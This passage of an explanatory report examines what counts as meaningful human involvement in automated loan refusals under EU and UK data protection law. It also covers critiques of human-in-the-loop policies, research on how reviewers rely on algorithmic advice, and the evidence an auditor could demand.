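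Without this ruling, the applicant might have had nobody to question, because the lender would not know how the agency calculated the score and the agency would say it had made no decision. Article 22 now applies to the agency even when an employee of the lender makes the final decision, if that employee always follows a poor score. The agency needs its own legal basis and may need its own reviewer who can correct the score when the applicant explains the fall in his income.

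The court did not say what percentage of a lender's decisions must follow the score for the lender to count as drawing strongly on it. Like approval rates, agreement alone would be weak evidence.

Unlike the AI Act, Article 22 does not divide duties between developers and deployers. Hennis (2026) points out in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* that Uber built its own system and still had to provide meaningful human involvement. In 2023, an appeal court in Amsterdam found that human involvement in Uber's decisions to dismiss several drivers was little more than symbolic.

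In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A lender should check whether the wording has changed before relying on that exception.

### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have been fully in force since February 5, 2026. A decision is now based solely on automated processing if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. A parallel rule for the police, in the Data Protection Act's provisions on *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

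A credit score is a form of profiling. The more the refusal depends on it, the harder it will be for the lender to show that the employee was meaningfully involved. This is consistent with the SCHUFA ruling, which UK courts may take into account but are not bound by.

The new law also makes automation easier. Unless a decision uses sensitive data, a UK lender no longer needs the applicant's consent, a contract that makes automation necessary or a law that authorises it. In most cases it can rely on its own legitimate interests. But it must tell the applicant about the decision, let him make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if he asks for it. He can therefore still report his parental leave.

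The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, explains the new rules in its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). A decision falls outside the rules only if a person's involvement is active and not tokenistic, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's commentary, *New ICO guidance on ADM*. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the ICO expected to finish the guidance later in 2026 and must then write a statutory code of practice. Ministers can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

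The ICO has evidence that organisations misjudge whether their decisions are solely automated. It spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many who automate parts of recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions, as Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision making mean for AI* reports. Many had described their software as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, but a lender could easily make the same mistake if it considers who signs the letter and ignores what that person does before signing.

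Under both the UK and EU tests, an applicant can demand a second review if the system decides alone, but these rules give him no such right if the employee takes a real part in the decision and makes a mistake. A lender can avoid this odd result by offering a review to everyone it refuses.

### What the committee and the critics object to

In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The committee found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. According to Crick's summary in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee reasoned that a reviewer has to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output.

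Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on her view in the time available. If the loan employee sees only the score and the word "refuse", she is present but uninformed. If she has the whole file but reads the score first, she may be informed but not independent. If she reaches her own view but needs a manager's signature to approve the loan, she may lack the power to act on it.

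The committee also objected that large technology companies can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to find or prevent faults. It asked the government for an AI bill and a new regulator. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government's deadline for responding has passed without any commitments, so the committee's view is not law.

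In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies. Some forbid solely automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argued that all of them depend on people noticing when an algorithm is wrong, which experiments suggest people can't do reliably.

Green also argued that such policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. If an agency can answer objections by promising that a person will check the output, it has less reason to fix the algorithm or do without it.

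His alternative has two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. Second, the public must be able to review that justification, and the agency can't go ahead without democratic approval. A public lender would have to test its reviewers before launch, for example on old applications with known outcomes, and publish the results. If the reviewers couldn't find the system's mistakes, the lender could not cite their review as a safeguard.

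This would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, which seems right for public bodies. But trial results may not hold once reviewers get used to the system or have more cases to handle, so the agency would need to repeat the tests. Private lenders have no similar democratic approval process, so a regulator would have to take that role.

An experiment with 292 students at ETH Zurich gives some support to Green's concern. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, who ran the experiment, describe it in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the two so that their advice was almost identical, and told the students that both were equally accurate on average.

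When the students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% preferred the model. That share was 7 percentage points higher when they could adjust the advice, but their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and tended to make smaller adjustments when they did correct a large one. This happened whether the advice came from the model or from a person.

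Having a human in the loop therefore made people more willing to use the algorithm without improving its results, which is the combination Green warns about. The experiment only partly applies to the loan case, because the students had a short profile and couldn't question the person it described, so they had little chance to learn a fact like the parental leave. Predictions that followed the model's advice were slightly less accurate than those that followed a person's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

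### The jobs that a person in the loop may have

Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often require a person without deciding what she is for. They describe nine roles, which look like this in the loan example:

| Role | What the employee does | Does she need information that the system lacks? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds the mistake about his income | Usually |
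| Resilience | Handles applications when the system fails | No, but she needs the skill to do so |
| Justificatory | Gives reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Hears him as a person | No |
| Accountability | Answers for the decision | No |
| Stand-in | Shows that a human was involved | No |
| Friction | Slows the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that software could take | No |
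| Interface | Helps him use the system and understand it | Sometimes, if she passes on what he tells her |

A law is hard to enforce if it doesn't specify the employee's role, because she can succeed in one role and fail in another. For example, she may listen courteously to an applicant but miss an error in the score. The roles can also conflict. A lender that wants her to add friction should welcome slow reviews, while one that wants her to be a good interface for applicants will try to speed them up.

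Crootof and colleagues warn in particular against adding a person to fix a machine's faults. The combination may have the weaknesses of both, along with new problems in the handover between them, though lawmakers tend to assume it will combine their strengths. If the system misreads every period of parental leave, the lender should add a question to the form, because asking an employee to spot each case would be slower and less reliable.

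### The case for keeping the requirement

The applicant knows about his parental leave, so he needs an employee who will listen and can change the result, even if that employee couldn't have found the error alone. The critics show that people often miss a system's errors, but experiments in which people check outputs without access to the person concerned provide little evidence about cases like his.

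Reviewing only the refusals that applicants object to can also make better use of the employee's time. Suppose the lender refuses 1,000 applicants a week and the employee has 2,000 minutes for reviews. If she reviews every refusal, she has two minutes for each. If 50 applicants object and she reviews only those, she has 40 minutes for each, enough to phone the applicant and check a payslip. But some people with good grounds won't object, because they don't know that a system was involved or don't expect anyone to listen. The lender should therefore tell each refused applicant the main facts behind the decision, and also review a random sample of the refusals that no one objects to.

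Removing the requirement would take away one of the few legal reasons a lender has to employ someone who can reverse a refusal, without improving the algorithms. Written limits on automation also depend on the requirement, since a right to refuse automation means little if the organisation has no other way to make the decision. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions stay responsive partly because they need people to run them, the loss would be larger than an audit of any single lender could show.

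These are good reasons to keep a right to human review, but not to count every reviewer as a safeguard. The law could keep the right and adopt Green's burden of proof, so that organisations must show their oversight works before they get credit for it.

### Evidence that an auditor could demand

Organisations often offer weak evidence of oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams asked to document human oversight tend to point to an organisational chart. An unofficial guide, *EU AI Act human oversight*, recommends looking at what the overseer could see and do. For example, an override is defective if the overseer has to escalate it or if nobody records it.

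| What the lender claims | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer is informed | A training certificate | Copies of what was on her screen, and records of calls to applicants |
| She has authority | An organisational chart | Refusals she reversed without a manager's approval, and no targets that penalise reversals |
| She has time | A written procedure | The number of cases per shift, and whether hard cases take her longer |
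| She reaches her own view | Her signature | Answers recorded before she saw the score |
| Applicants can add facts | An address on the refusal letter | The share of objections that changed a decision, and the fact behind each change |
| Her reviews improve decisions | The number of overrides | Repayment records for loans she approved against the system's advice |

The auditor could test how strongly reviewers draw on the score by giving them copies of old applications. Half would see a risk of 14% on a file, and the other half would see 6% on the same file. If 5% of the first group and 95% of the second approve the loan, the score is in effect making the decision. If the figures are 40% and 60%, other information in the file matters too. The auditor could also plant errors, as in the mammogram experiment, to see whether reviewers notice a plainly wrong score.

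When an employee approves an applicant who had been refused, the lender later finds out whether she was right. Suppose she approves 200 such applicants with an average estimated risk of 14%. If the estimates were accurate and she knew nothing useful beyond them, about 28 would default. If only ten do, she has almost certainly added information. If each repaid loan gains the lender 1 and each default loses it 9, her decisions have gained it 100, while random reversals would have lost it about 80.

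The system may overestimate everyone's risk, in which case a random choice of applicants would have done well too. The lender can check by approving a small random sample of the applicants the system refuses. This would also reveal good borrowers whose refusals the employee never overturned.

An auditor cannot tell from repayment records whether the reviewer enforced a legal limit. The auditor needs a record of what data the system used, what the applicant agreed to and whether anyone acted on his objection. An EU lender that used his health data in an automated decision without his explicit consent or a law that permitted it broke Article 22 of the GDPR, even if he repaid the loan in full.
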